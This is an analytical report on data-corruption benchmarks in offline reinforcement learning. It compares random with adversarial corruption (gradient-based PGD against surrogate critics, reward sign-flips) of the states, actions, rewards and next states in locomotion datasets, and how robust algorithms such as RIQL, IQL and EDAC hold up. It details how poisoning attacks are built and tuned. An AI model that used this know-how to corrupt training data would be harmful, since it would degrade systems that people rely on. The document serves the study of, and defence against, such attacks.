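For random next-state corruption on the same dataset, at a rate of 10 per cent and a scale of 0.5, ζ is about 15,100, which is 180 times smaller than for corrupted rewards. Yet UWMSG's average return was almost the same, at 2,190 with corrupted rewards and 2,279 with corrupted next states. EDAC's was about −4 in both cases. Only MSG did clearly worse with the larger ζ, averaging 539 with corrupted rewards and 2,123 with corrupted next states.

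The reward scale is in points of reward and the next-state scale is in standard deviations, so the two are not directly comparable. The paper reports that next-state corruption causes a larger drop than reward corruption does, even at a smaller cumulative level. That is true of the numbers as calculated, but it depends partly on the choice of units.

The paper warns that the approximation, used for simplicity, may not hold for rewards. For example, if the true reward is 3 and the false one is drawn at random between −30 and 30, the average change is about 15, not 30, so a better estimate for Walker2d would be about 1.4 million. The formula underestimates the change for adversarial rewards, since multiplying a reward of 3 by −3 changes it by 12. It also counts the next-state scale only once, although the straight-line distance between a true and a false state grows with the number of features.

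Even within one component, the same ζ can do different amounts of harm. Suppose ten similar transitions should all have a target of 200. If one target is too high by 60, the mean rises to 206 but the median stays at 200. If six targets are too high by 10 each, the total error is still 60 and the mean is still 206, but the median rises to 210. A critic trained with squared loss follows the mean, so it is equally wrong in both cases. A critic that behaves more like a median, as one trained with the Huber loss does for large errors, handles the single large error well but the six small ones badly.

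The effect of corruption also depends on the direction of the changes. On Hopper, random and adversarial next-state corruption had the same rate and scale, and therefore the same ζ of about 20,100, but UWMSG's return was 2,116 under random corruption and 931 under adversarial corruption. Algorithms also respond differently to the same increase in corruption. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale of random corruption, and so doubled ζ, IQL's average on Walker2d and Hopper barely changed, while CQL's fell by almost half.

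Both papers prove that the loss from corruption vanishes as the dataset grows, provided that ζ grows more slowly than the dataset. The benchmarks do not meet this condition, because with a fixed rate and scale, ζ divided by the number of transitions is always $c \times \epsilon$. A larger dataset therefore does not make the corruption term smaller.

The size of the bound is another difficulty. With its constants written out, Yang and colleagues' upper limit on the loss from corruption is

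$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $M$, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the data cover the policy's behaviour. With γ at 0.99 and ζ/N at 0.3, the bound is at least 11,000 times $R_{\max}$. No policy can earn a discounted return above 100 times $R_{\max}$, so at the benchmark's corruption level the bound does not rule out any possible return. The bound would fall below 100 times $R_{\max}$ on Walker2d only if ζ were less than about 8 for the entire dataset.

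### What happens as the rate changes

Tests at a single corruption rate of 30 per cent cannot show whether an algorithm's performance declines gradually or drops sharply with the first few errors. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the rate from 0 to 50 per cent on Walker2d, randomly corrupting one component of the data at a time. RIQL was the most robust overall, and its advantage was clearest when rewards or next states were corrupted. EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive at 10 per cent when states, rewards or next states were corrupted.

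Actions were the exception, as EDAC still scored 83.2 on Walker2d with 30 per cent of them corrupted, compared with between −0.2 and 4.3 for the other three components. For those three, a 10 per cent corruption rate is enough to do serious damage, so EDAC's near-zero scores in the main experiments do not mean that it takes a 30 per cent rate to break it.

UWMSG's performance declined more gradually when its developers raised the corruption rate and kept the scale fixed for each task. SQL's performance dropped more abruptly. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four components at once, SQL worked reasonably well at a rate of 10 per cent per component but failed at 20 per cent. Errors in the four components mostly fall on different transitions, so this increase raises the share of transitions with at least one error by more than 10 percentage points.

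Corrupting 10 per cent of transitions is a lot for a critic that learns by bootstrapping and, with γ at 0.99, has an effective horizon of roughly 100 steps. At that rate, the chance that 100 transitions in a row are clean is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A batch of 256 transitions contains about 26 corrupted ones. IQL's critic has the same problem, but its policy is trained by imitation, which limits the damage.

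At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that 100 transitions in a row are all clean is 37 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it is 90 per cent. The sweep has no results for rates between 0 and 10 per cent, so it does not show whether EDAC and MSG would work on a log with an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

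## How gradient-based corruption uses a learned critic

Random and adversarial corruption of states, actions and next states use the same size limits. Random corruption draws values at random within those limits, while adversarial corruption searches within them for values to which a trained critic gives low scores. This critic is a surrogate for the one that the tested algorithm will later learn from the corrupted data.

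### The search, step by step

For corrupted states, Yang and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Train an agent on the clean dataset. They use EDAC, which produces a policy $\pi_p$ and several critics, and they take the average of those critics as the surrogate $Q_p$.
2. Pick $cN$ transitions at random.
3. Give each of these transitions a vector $z$ with one entry per feature, starting somewhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The false state is $\hat{s} = s + z \cdot \mathrm{std}(s)$.
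4. Compute how $Q_p(\hat{s}, a)$ changes with each entry of $z$, and move $z$ a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Clip $z$, which means resetting any entry that has left the range to the nearest limit. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 100 updates with a step size of 0.01.
6. Save the dataset with $\hat{s}$ in place of $s$.

Written as plain gradient descent, one update is

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(z - 0.01\,\nabla_z Q_p(s + z \cdot \mathrm{std}(s),\, a),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big).$$

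This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Yang and colleagues adapted from earlier attacks on neural networks. The limit applies to each feature separately, so the permitted states form a box around the true state. Clipping projects any point outside the box back onto its surface.

Suppose a robot's true speed is 2 metres per second, the standard deviation of speed is 3, and the surrogate gives higher values to faster states. If the entry for speed starts at 0.4, the corrupted speed starts at 3.2 metres per second. If each of 100 updates lowers the entry by 0.01, it ends at −0.6, and the dataset records a speed of 0.2 metres per second. The same updates also change the other features, each in whichever direction lowers the value.

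PGD does not always find the lowest value in the box, because it follows the local slope from a single starting point and a neural network's output can have many local minima. It is still far more efficient than guessing. If a critic changed equally with each of Hopper's 11 state features, the best of 50 random draws would lower its value by only about 40 per cent as much as the best corner of the box. Xu and colleagues use guessing for a different purpose, to perturb observations while a trained policy is running. They draw 50 perturbed states and keep the one that most changes the action of a pretrained IQL policy.

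The search also requires little computation compared with training. Corrupting 30 per cent of Hopper's 402,000 transitions takes about 12 million gradient evaluations, while an algorithm that trains for three million updates on batches of 256 processes 768 million records.

### What the search minimises

The objective depends on the target component:

$$\text{state:}\quad \min_{\hat{s}}\; Q_p(\hat{s}, a)$$

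$$\text{action:}\quad \min_{\hat{a}}\; Q_p(s, \hat{a})$$

$$\text{next state:}\quad \min_{\hat{s}'}\; Q_p(\hat{s}', \pi_p(\hat{s}'))$$

Each minimum is taken over the box around the true value. The next-state objective needs the surrogate's policy to supply an action at $\hat{s}'$ because a transition does not include the robot's action in the next state. The result estimates how much reward would follow from $\hat{s}'$, and corresponds to $V(s')$ in the training target.

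All three searches lower the surrogate's value, but they do not all lower the values that the tested algorithm learns. In the earlier example, a reward of 3 and a next state worth 200 gave a target of 201. If the search replaces the action with one that the surrogate values at 150, the record still contains the reward and next state that followed the original action, so the target is still about 201. A critic trained on this record learns to overvalue the poor action by about 50. False states have the same effect, because the record credits an action with a good outcome in a state where it would probably do badly.

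A false next state causes the opposite error: the target falls, and the critic undervalues an action that was perfectly sound.

In Xu and colleagues' trajectory format, one altered state can cause both errors. Their search uses only $Q_p(\hat{s}, a)$, but a state where the recorded action has a low value is often a poor state in general, so the alteration probably also lowers the target of the preceding transition.

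The next-state objective in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* is slightly different:

$$\min_{\hat{s}'}\; Q_p(s', \pi_p(\hat{s}')).$$

Here the critic evaluates the true next state, and the false one only affects the policy's choice of action. That would suit an attack on a deployed robot, which is in $s'$ while its sensors report $\hat{s}'$. It suits a corrupted dataset less well, because the learner calculates its target from the false state alone. The gradient would also be weak near the true state, since the policy's action there should already be close to the one the critic rates highest, and small changes around a maximum have little effect. The difference may only be a notation error.

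### Rewards need no search

Adversarial reward corruption uses neither a critic nor a gradient. The experimenter picks transitions at random and sets

$$\hat{r} = -\epsilon\, r.$$

Multiplying a reward by $-\epsilon$ flips its sign at a scale of 1, and at a scale of 3 it also triples its size. The true and corrupted rewards differ by $(1 + \epsilon)|r|$, so the scale does not directly measure the distance between them. At a scale of zero, a corrupted state would be unchanged, but a corrupted reward would become zero.

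This form of corruption has a simple effect on a learner that averages over many similar transitions. If the corruption rate is $c$, the average reward for an action becomes

$$(1 - c)\,r - c\,\epsilon\, r = \big(1 - c(1 + \epsilon)\big)\,r.$$

The factor is 0.4 with the main settings of Yang and colleagues, and with UWMSG's settings it is 0.2 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 0.4 for Hopper. A positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged. At a rate of 0.3, the factor becomes negative when the scale exceeds 2.33, and a learner that averaged perfectly would then seek the policy with the lowest true return. A learner that followed the median would be safer, because the median stays at the true reward as long as fewer than half of the similar records are corrupted.

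Adversarial reward corruption also makes smaller changes than random corruption. Flipping the sign of a reward of 3 changes it by 6, while random replacement changes it by about 15 on average. Comparing the two therefore means comparing large unsystematic errors with smaller systematic ones.

### Step sizes and surrogate critics

The papers share this general method but use different critics and step sizes. The table covers only components corrupted by gradient search.

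| Method tested | Surrogate critic | Updates | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWMSG | MSG for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, EDAC for Hopper | 10 steps of ε/10 | Next state |
| RIQL | EDAC, average of its critics | 100 steps of 0.01 | State, action, next state |
| RDT | IQL | 100 steps of 0.01 | State, action |
| RPEX, online phase | EDAC | 2 steps of 0.1 | Next state |

The UWMSG experiments use EDAC for Hopper because it did much better than MSG on that task with clean data. An accurate surrogate helps the attacker, since the gradients of a poor critic may point towards states that are not actually bad. In 2025, Xu and Chen continued to use pretrained critics with PGD. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* kept the EDAC surrogate but cut the search to two steps for data collected online.

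How far these searches get depends on the exact update rule, which the written descriptions don't specify. Yang and colleagues call the updates gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, which could mean that each entry of $z$ moves by 0.01 times its gradient. Many PGD attacks use only the gradient's sign, so each entry moves by exactly 0.01. The Adam optimiser would behave much like the sign rule here, because it divides each entry's gradient by its recent size, so an entry whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about 0.01 per step.

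With the raw gradient, how far a feature moves depends on how steep the critic is. If the value changes by 20 for each standard deviation of a feature, one step moves that feature by 0.2, and it can cross the box in 10 steps at a scale of 1 or 20 steps at a scale of 2. If the value changes by only 0.5, the feature moves by 0.5 in 100 steps and may never reach the edge. Critic values on the locomotion tasks can run into the hundreds, so the critic is probably steep enough to push many features to the edge. On a task with small rewards, the same step size could barely move them.

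With sign steps, 100 updates of 0.01 can move an entry by at most 1, whatever the scale. That is enough to get from the centre of the box to its edge at scale 1, but only halfway at scale 2. UWMSG's rule avoids this limit because its steps grow with the scale, and ten of them always add up to ε. The next table shows the average movement towards lower value, in standard deviations, assuming each feature's slope keeps the same sign throughout the box.

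| Sign steps | Starting point | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 0.01 | Centre of the box | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 of 0.01 | Random | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 10 of ε/10 | Centre of the box | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 of ε/10 | Random | 0.75 | 1.50 |

With a random start and steps of 0.01, half of the features reach the limit at a scale of 1, but only a quarter do at a scale of 2. Most of the extra change at the larger scale would then be noise left over from the starting point. An experimenter who doubled the scale and saw little extra harm might conclude that the algorithm was robust, when the search had run out of steps. Making the step size proportional to the scale, or checking how many features finish at the limit, would rule this out.

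The two-step search used for RPEX is even more sensitive to the update rule. Sign steps would move each feature by at most 0.2, so at a scale of 1 the result would differ little from random noise. Raw gradients could cross the box in a single step if the critic is steep.

The choice of surrogate may also affect the comparison between algorithms. Yang and colleagues test EDAC among other algorithms. An EDAC critic trained on the corrupted dataset probably has slopes closer to the EDAC surrogate's than an IQL critic does, so the attack may work better against EDAC. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, IQL would have any such disadvantage instead.

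Offline critics are often pessimistic surrogates, giving low values to unfamiliar actions whether or not those actions are bad. The search may therefore push recorded actions away from the data rather than towards behaviour that would fail. The corrupted actions may even fall outside the range of torques that the motors can produce, since the box limits only their distance from the original actions.

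### Equal scale is not equal distance

At the same scale, adversarial corruption usually changes the data more than random corruption does. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, so its root-mean-square length over $d$ features is $\sqrt{d/3}$. If the critic rises or falls steadily with each feature, a successful adversarial search ends at a corner of the box, where every feature has moved as far as it can and the total distance is $\sqrt{d}$.

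| Altered component | Features | Random noise | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper state | 11 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| HalfCheetah or Walker2d state | 17 | 2.38 | 4.12 |
| Hopper action | 3 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| HalfCheetah or Walker2d action | 6 | 1.41 | 2.45 |

Distances are in standard deviations at a scale of 1. The corner is always $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) times as far away as typical noise. An incomplete search ends between these two distances. For example, with random starts and 100 sign steps of 0.01, the root-mean-square distance for a Hopper state would be about 2.71.

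An adversarial result can therefore be worse than a random one partly because the changes are larger. Suppose that the surrogate's value rises by 5 for each standard deviation of each Hopper state feature. Uniform noise typically changes the value by about 9.6 and a randomly chosen corner by about 16.6, with increases as likely as decreases in both cases. The corner that PGD searches for always lowers it by 55. In this example, the larger distance accounts for a factor of 1.73 and the direction for a factor of 3.32.

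Random corners of the perturbation box would make a useful control because they have the same size limit and the same distance from the original data as a completed PGD attack, but use no information from a critic. If they did as much harm as PGD, the learned critic would add nothing to the attack. Direction does seem to matter, since *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that gradient-guided changes to randomly chosen records did more damage than random noise.

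### Errors that do not average out

The direction of the changes matters most when a learner averages. Behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss, for instance, learns the average recorded action for each state. Suppose that 30 per cent of the actions are corrupted at a scale of 1, and that the surrogate's value rises linearly with the torque at one joint. A completed search lowers each corrupted torque by one standard deviation, so the average shifts by

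$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1) = -0.3$$

standard deviations. The policy learns to push too weakly in every state where this holds, and a larger dataset does not help, because the new records have the same bias.

Random noise at the same rate and scale averages zero, so it does not change the expected action. It does add variance of 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.1. Over 100 similar records, this leaves an error of about 0.03 standard deviations in the average, a tenth of the shift under PGD. Over 10,000 records, the error falls to about 0.003. This may partly explain why random action corruption did so little harm to behaviour cloning in the results of Yang and colleagues.

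The linear critic is the simplest case. If the search moves the torques by only 0.75 standard deviations on average, the shift is 0.225 instead of 0.3. A real critic's values also probably peak at some torque and fall when the torque is weaker or stronger. When the recorded torque is at the peak, both directions lower the value, so the search may raise some torques and lower others. Those changes cancel in the average, much as random corners would. The bias is larger when the recorded torques lie mostly on one side of the peak, because the search then moves them further from the better action. This is probably common in the medium-replay datasets, which contain many poor early attempts.

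A method that uses a critic to choose which actions to imitate has some protection. PGD selects actions that a critic trained on clean data rates badly, and the method would give those actions little weight if its own critic also rated them badly. With IQL's imitation weights, the shift in the example would fall from 0.3 to about 0.02 standard deviations if the learned critic rated each altered action 1 lower than the original. However, the altered records pair these actions with good outcomes, and training on them raises the critic's ratings of the actions. The protection depends on the clean records outweighing that effect.

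### What the benchmark attacker knows

To train the surrogate, the experimenter who plays the attacker needs the complete clean dataset, including the rewards, and enough computing power to train an offline agent. Setting the box also requires the standard deviation of every feature. Flipping rewards requires much less, since anyone able to edit a reward can change its sign.

The attacker has little control over where to use this knowledge because the transitions are picked at random. A record from a routine step is as likely to change as one from the moment before a fall. The search also treats each record separately, without accounting for how the changes will combine during training, although similar states tend to receive similar changes. An attacker who could train a surrogate on the clean data could presumably also choose which records to alter or model the learner's training, as stronger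 attacks do.

The attacker also doesn't adapt to the algorithm under test. The code that Yang, Zhong and colleagues released saves the corrupted data and loads it for later training. The public code for UWMSG, *Uncertainty Weighted MSG for Offline RL with Data Corruption* (YangRui2015), similarly uses a saved dataset for each rate and scale of adversarial next-state corruption. Reusing a file is a fair way to compare algorithms because they all face the same errors. But if repeated runs also share a file, the reported spread between them leaves out any variation from training a different surrogate or drawing different records.

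The defending algorithms, by contrast, are partly adapted to the attack. Xu and colleagues turn on RDT's action correction only when actions are corrupted, and its reward correction only when rewards are corrupted. Yang and colleagues choose RIQL's settings separately for each task and corrupted component. Someone with a real corrupted dataset might not know which component was corrupted.

The theory behind UWMSG assumes a different attacker from the one used in the experiments. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, the theoretical adversary changes rewards and next states during data collection, before the collector sees them. A false next state can therefore affect the collector's next action and the rest of the trajectory. In the experiments, the attacker edits the data only after collection has finished, so the robot responded to the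 true states throughout.

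## Whether adversarial corruption does more harm than random noise

Yang and colleagues concluded that adversarial corruption is the harder test. With 30 per cent of transitions corrupted at a scale of 1, they reported that every algorithm's performance dropped more under adversarial corruption than under random corruption. IQL's average over the three locomotion tasks and four target components was 43.6 under random corruption and 33.1 under adversarial corruption, while RIQL's was 60.0 and 56.2.

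Each of these averages combines four kinds of corruption that behave quite differently. The table below compares the random and adversarial scores for each algorithm on each task. Yang and colleagues do not report the counts and averages, which were calculated for this report from the printed scores. Behaviour cloning (BC) is missing from the reward and next-state rows because it uses neither rewards nor next states.

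| Component | Comparisons | Adversarial score lower | Adversarial score higher | Equal | Mean, random | Mean, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 56.0 | 28.9 |
| Next state | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| Reward | 18 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| State | 21 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 17.8 | 26.1 |

Adversarial corruption of actions did more harm than random noise every time, and adversarial corruption of next states did more harm most of the time. For rewards, adversarial corruption was more often less harmful than random noise, and for states it nearly always was.

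Across the seven algorithms, the mean score was 33.9 under random corruption and 28.4 under adversarial corruption, a fall of 5.5 points. The action results contributed a fall of 6.8 points, more than the whole difference, and the next-state results contributed a fall of 1.5, while the state and reward results contributed rises of 2.1 and 0.8. Without the action results, five of the seven algorithms (BC, EDAC, MSG, SQL and RIQL) have a higher average under adversarial corruption than under random corruption. RIQL's average, for example, rises from 55.8 to 57.1.

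### Actions and next states

The result for action corruption is clear by the standards of these benchmarks. In 19 of the 21 comparisons, the gap between the random and adversarial scores exceeds the sum of their standard deviations across seeds. On Hopper, EDAC scored 100.8 under random action corruption, the best of any algorithm, but 25.7 under adversarial corruption. RIQL held up better than the other critic-based algorithms, but its average fell from 72.7 to 53.8.

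At the same scale, a completed adversarial search moves the data about 1.73 times as far as typical random noise, so the attack might do more harm only because its changes are larger. Yang and colleagues also ran both kinds of corruption at a scale of 2 on Walker2d and Hopper, which allows a rough check. Uniform noise at scale 2 has a root-mean-square size of 2/√3, or about 1.15 standard deviations per feature, while an adversarial change at scale 1 cannot exceed 1 standard deviation in any feature. If only size mattered, random noise at scale 2 should do more harm than the attack at scale 1.

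The next table gives the average scores on those two tasks, again calculated from the printed results and leaving BC out of the averages for corrupted rewards and next states.

| Component | Random, scale 1 | Random, scale 2 | Adversarial, scale 1 | Adversarial, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 63.8 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 12.0 |
| Next state | 17.5 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| Reward | 48.3 | 40.5 | 53.7 | 20.7 |
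| State | 19.7 | 21.6 | 30.8 | 31.0 |

For actions, the smaller adversarial changes did more harm than the larger random ones, leaving an average score of 30.9 compared with 47.4. This held in 12 of the 14 comparisons, the exceptions being CQL on both tasks. The direction of the changes therefore matters for actions, as one would expect if errors average out only when their direction is random.

The attack can also work without misleading a critic. BC learns none, yet adversarial action corruption cut its average from 25.7 to 11.6.

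The results for next-state corruption point the same way but are harder to interpret, because random corruption had already reduced many scores to almost zero. On Hopper, EDAC and CQL both went from 0.8 to 0.6, which counts as a fall in the tally but means very little. The score under random corruption was above 10 in ten of the 18 comparisons, and in nine of those ten the score was lower under adversarial corruption. The exception was RIQL on Hopper, which rose from 51.5 to 65.7, although the adversarial score had a standard deviation of 21.1. IQL dropped from 36.7 to 26.7 on HalfCheetah and from 17.7 to about zero on Walker2d.

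For next states, though, comparing scales does not separate the effect of the corruption's size from the effect of its direction very well. The average score was 14.9 under random noise at scale 2 and 13.3 under adversarial corruption at scale 1, and RIQL accounts for most of both averages.

### The reward result depends on the scale

At scale 1, adversarial reward corruption often did less harm than random corruption. This is unsurprising because flipping a reward's sign usually changes it much less than replacing it with a random value does.

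Algorithms that did badly with random rewards did better with flipped ones. EDAC's average rose from 15.2 to 39.6, MSG's from 20.3 to 26.6 and SQL's from 42.6 to 59.6. The averages of the three algorithms that had done best with random rewards fell, RIQL's from 70.5 to 65.0, IQL's from 59.1 to 57.8 and CQL's from 57.6 to 38.3.

At scale 2 the comparison reverses. Adversarial rewards gave the lower score in all 12 comparisons on Walker2d and Hopper, compared with six of 12 on the same tasks at scale 1. The formula for the average reward suggests why. Multiplying 30 per cent of the rewards by −2 leaves an average of

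$$0.7\,r + 0.3 \times (-2r) = 0.1\,r,$$

so the signal almost vanishes. Doubling the range of the random rewards to ±60 adds scatter but leaves the average at 0.7 times the true reward.

Walker2d also shows the advantage of RIQL's Huber loss. When the adversarial scale doubled, IQL fell from 73.5 to 22.9, while RIQL fell only from 85.0 to 81.1. The protection was much weaker on Hopper, where RIQL fell from 65.8 to 35.5.

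For rewards, whether adversarial corruption does more harm than random noise therefore depends on the corruption scale. In benchmarks that use a scale of 1, sign flips tend to do less harm than noise, while in those that use a scale of 2 they do more.

### False states do less harm when a critic chooses them

The result for corrupted states is the unexpected one. Xu and Chen say the adversarial search is meant to maximise the damage to the agent's performance, yet 17 of the 21 scores were higher under adversarial corruption than under random noise.

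Some scores were much lower with random corruption of states than with adversarial corruption. On Walker2d, CQL scored 19.4 with random corruption and 61.8 with adversarial corruption, and RIQL scored 28.4 and 70.0. On Hopper, EDAC scored 1.0 and 36.2, and CQL scored 42.8 and 78.0.

Scores near zero have little room to fall, which might inflate the count of rises. Eleven of the 21 scores under random corruption were below 10, but eight of the other ten were also higher under adversarial corruption. The remaining two were both on Hopper, where IQL fell from 52.0 to 32.8 and RIQL from 62.4 to 50.8. Many of the changes are small, and only nine of the 17 rises exceed the sum of the two standard deviations. The 21 comparisons are also not independent, since they involve only three tasks and one attack method.

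Tuning could explain part of RIQL's improvement but is unlikely to be the main reason. Yang and colleagues chose its settings separately for random and adversarial corruption. On Walker2d, they used a Huber threshold of 0.1 for random corruption of states and 1.0 for adversarial corruption. But on HalfCheetah the settings were identical and RIQL still rose from 27.3 to 35.7, and the other algorithms also tended to improve.

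The pattern also holds at the larger corruption scale of 2, where adversarial corruption of states gave higher scores than random corruption in 11 of 14 comparisons. Yang and colleagues noted that CQL was an exception to the usual drop at this scale. Its average over all four components rose from 22.2 under random corruption to 23.6 under adversarial corruption because its state scores rose from 12.5 to 63.3 on Walker2d and from 29.2 to 52.6 on Hopper. On the other three components, CQL did worse overall under adversarial corruption.

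An attacker would therefore usually have damaged these algorithms more by adding random noise to the states than by using a critic to choose the changes. A high score under adversarial state corruption is weak evidence that an algorithm can withstand hostile changes to the states.

### The same comparison in other experiments

Xu and colleagues provide a fairly independent check because they used smaller datasets, added tasks for a kitchen robot and a robotic hand, stored the data as trajectories, and used an IQL surrogate. They also tested two methods that Yang and colleagues did not, RBC, which is a version of BC that gives less weight to actions it predicts badly, and DeFog, which is a transformer designed for data with missing frames.

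The table gives their averages over nine tasks, with the random score first and the adversarial score second. It omits UWMSG's reward scores because the printed adversarial average does not match the individual task scores.

| Algorithm | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 27.2, 31.2 | 26.6, 6.3 | 38.9, 38.9 |
| RBC | 30.2, 30.6 | 30.7, 12.2 | 40.1, 40.1 |
| DeFog | 33.9, 36.2 | 38.7, 22.0 | 41.6, 37.6 |
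| CQL | 2.8, 2.1 | 4.7, 2.7 | 3.8, 4.3 |
| UWMSG | 2.2, 2.9 | 5.2, 5.6 | omitted |
| RIQL | 25.4, 32.0 | 28.0, 19.2 | 34.7, 39.2 |
| DT | 46.0, 48.4 | 38.5, 22.1 | 50.9, 54.7 |
| RDT | 53.6, 56.0 | 56.3, 45.3 | 63.5, 61.5 |

Compared with random corruption, adversarial corruption of states gives seven of the eight algorithms a higher average score, while adversarial corruption of actions gives seven a lower one. The exceptions, CQL for states and UWMSG for actions, score so low throughout that their differences mean little. Results for corrupted rewards are mixed, as they were for Yang and colleagues at scale 1.

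The individual task scores are less one-sided than the averages. In 72 comparisons of state corruption, the score was higher under adversarial than random corruption in 42, lower in 23 and equal in seven. For action corruption, it was higher in ten, lower in 53 and equal in nine. Without CQL and UWMSG, which scored near zero on many tasks, the adversarial score was higher in 37 of 54 state comparisons and lower in 47 of 54 action comparisons. Adversarial corruption was therefore very consistently more harmful than random corruption for actions, but only tended to be less harmful for states. Most of the state differences were also small. DT and RDT, for example, each scored only 2.4 points higher under adversarial corruption.

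In the trajectory format, Xu and colleagues' data had no clean copies of the false states, yet RIQL still scored 6.6 points higher with adversarial states than with random ones. The state result therefore can't be explained by clean copies protecting the critics.

Yang, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the uncertainty-weighting method TRACER in 2024, found the same pattern with it. On all three locomotion tasks, TRACER scored higher under adversarial than random corruption of states, including 70.0 compared with 32.7 on Walker2d, but lower under adversarial than random corruption of actions. Most of the scores for other algorithms in that comparison repeat those of the earlier paper, so only the TRACER results add much new evidence.

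Their test with all four components corrupted together is more informative, because it shows which effect is larger. Among the seven algorithms that learn values, adversarial corruption gave a lower score than random noise in 16 of 21 comparisons, a higher score in four and the same score in one. TRACER's average fell from 28.5 under random noise to 20.6 under adversarial corruption, and RIQL's fell from 23.3 to 17.3. Yang, Wang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks are more damaging than random noise. That is fair for this combination, but it doesn't extend to each component separately.

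The closest thing to a replication is Xu and Chen (2025), who retrained IQL and RIQL with three seeds, with and without their modified optimiser. They tested corrupted states alone and a mixture of corrupted states, actions and rewards.

RIQL scored higher with adversarially corrupted states than with randomly corrupted ones in all six comparisons. With the ordinary optimiser, its average was 33.5 under random corruption and 43.2 under adversarial corruption. IQL scored higher under adversarial corruption in only two of six comparisons, and its average fell from 34.7 under random corruption to 31.1. For the mixture, adversarial corruption gave the lower score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

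In the individual IQL scores, the effect of the state attack appears to depend on the task. Each pair below lists the random score first.

| IQL, corrupted states | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 21.4, 32.6 | 27.2, 37.7 | 52.0, 32.8 |
| Xu and Chen | 21.0, 30.3 | 24.7, 21.2 | 58.4, 41.9 |

Both teams found that adversarial corruption harmed IQL less than random corruption on HalfCheetah and more on Hopper, by similar amounts. Their results disagree on Walker2d, where the standard deviations are large. Averaging across the tasks therefore hides two opposite results for IQL that both seem repeatable.

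Xu and Chen's figures also contradict the general claim that every algorithm does worse under adversarial corruption. RIQL's average over states and the mixture was 34.0 under random corruption and 38.2 under adversarial corruption. Yang and colleagues had found that RIQL did slightly worse under adversarial corruption, but they averaged over a different set of components. Which type of corruption seems to harm RIQL more depends on the components included in the average.

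Other recent experiments cannot settle the question because Liu and colleagues, *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* and *Drift Q-Learning* do not compare random and adversarial corruption on actions alone.

### Possible reasons for the mild state attack

None of these papers includes an experiment that would explain the state result, so what follows is partly conjecture. A good explanation has to account for scores being higher under adversarial corruption than under random noise. A failed attack would not explain this, because it should do about as much harm as noise of the same size.

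States that the surrogate's critics value poorly might not mislead an algorithm that learns a different critic. This mismatch probably weakens the attack somewhat, but several results count against it as the main reason. The same EDAC surrogate produced a very effective attack on actions. EDAC itself, whose critics should be most similar to the surrogate's, improved from 1.0 to 36.2 on Hopper with adversarial states. The pattern also persisted in Xu and colleagues' experiments when the surrogate was IQL. Finally, a mismatch does not explain why the attack would do less harm than random noise.

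One could test this by generating a separate attack for each algorithm, using a critic that algorithm learned from clean data. If mismatch matters, scores under state corruption should fall sharply.

The attack may be mild because its search takes too few steps. If the search starts close to the true state and the critic is fairly flat there, 100 small updates could leave the false state nearer to the true one than a random draw would. The scores are compatible with this explanation, since doubling the adversarial scale left the average for states almost unchanged (30.8 and 31.0).

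The same search did much more harm to actions at the larger scale, where the average score fell from 30.9 at scale 1 to 12.0 at scale 2, so it evidently used the larger box. If every search had started at the true value and moved by exactly 0.01 per update, the larger box should not have changed the action scores. States could still differ from actions if the critic's slope is gentler for states. Measuring how far the states in the corrupted files are from the originals would show whether they do, and it requires no training.

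A false state does most harm when it resembles a real one, because the network then gets conflicting training targets for similar inputs. If two nearly identical postures are recorded with different torques, for example, the policy will learn a torque in between. A false state far from every clean state may do less damage, since a flexible network can fit it separately. A completed adversarial search moves states further than random noise does, so fewer of its false states might resemble clean ones.

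The results under random noise give some support for this. When the noise doubled in scale, RIQL's score on Walker2d rose from 28.4 to 50.3 and IQL's on Hopper rose from 52.0 to 69.7. But distance cannot fully explain the results. Random noise at scale 2 is larger on average than any adversarial change at scale 1, yet the mean score was only 21.6 under that noise, compared with 30.8 under the attack.

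The remaining possibility is that adversarial corruption is mild because it moves recorded states to where a good policy seldom goes. Suppose a record shows Walker2d upright and moving well, with a suitable torque at the hip. The search replaces this state with one to which the critic assigns a low value, perhaps slow and tilted forward. The policy may then learn the wrong torque for a body that is about to fall. A policy that walks well is rarely in that position, so the mistake does little harm in the clean simulator. Random noise changes the state in every direction, so some of its false records will land among the states that good walking passes through.

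Corrupting an action, by contrast, leaves the recorded state correct, so the wrong torque is attached to a state that the policy may well visit. This would explain why the same method does a lot of harm when applied to actions but little when applied to states.

This explanation fits the averages better than the others do, but it doesn't fit the Hopper results well. In two separate studies, IQL did worse on Hopper under adversarial corruption than under random corruption, while CQL did much better. The one-legged Hopper may depend more on recovering from bad positions, which would make errors in those positions more harmful, but then CQL should have done worse too.

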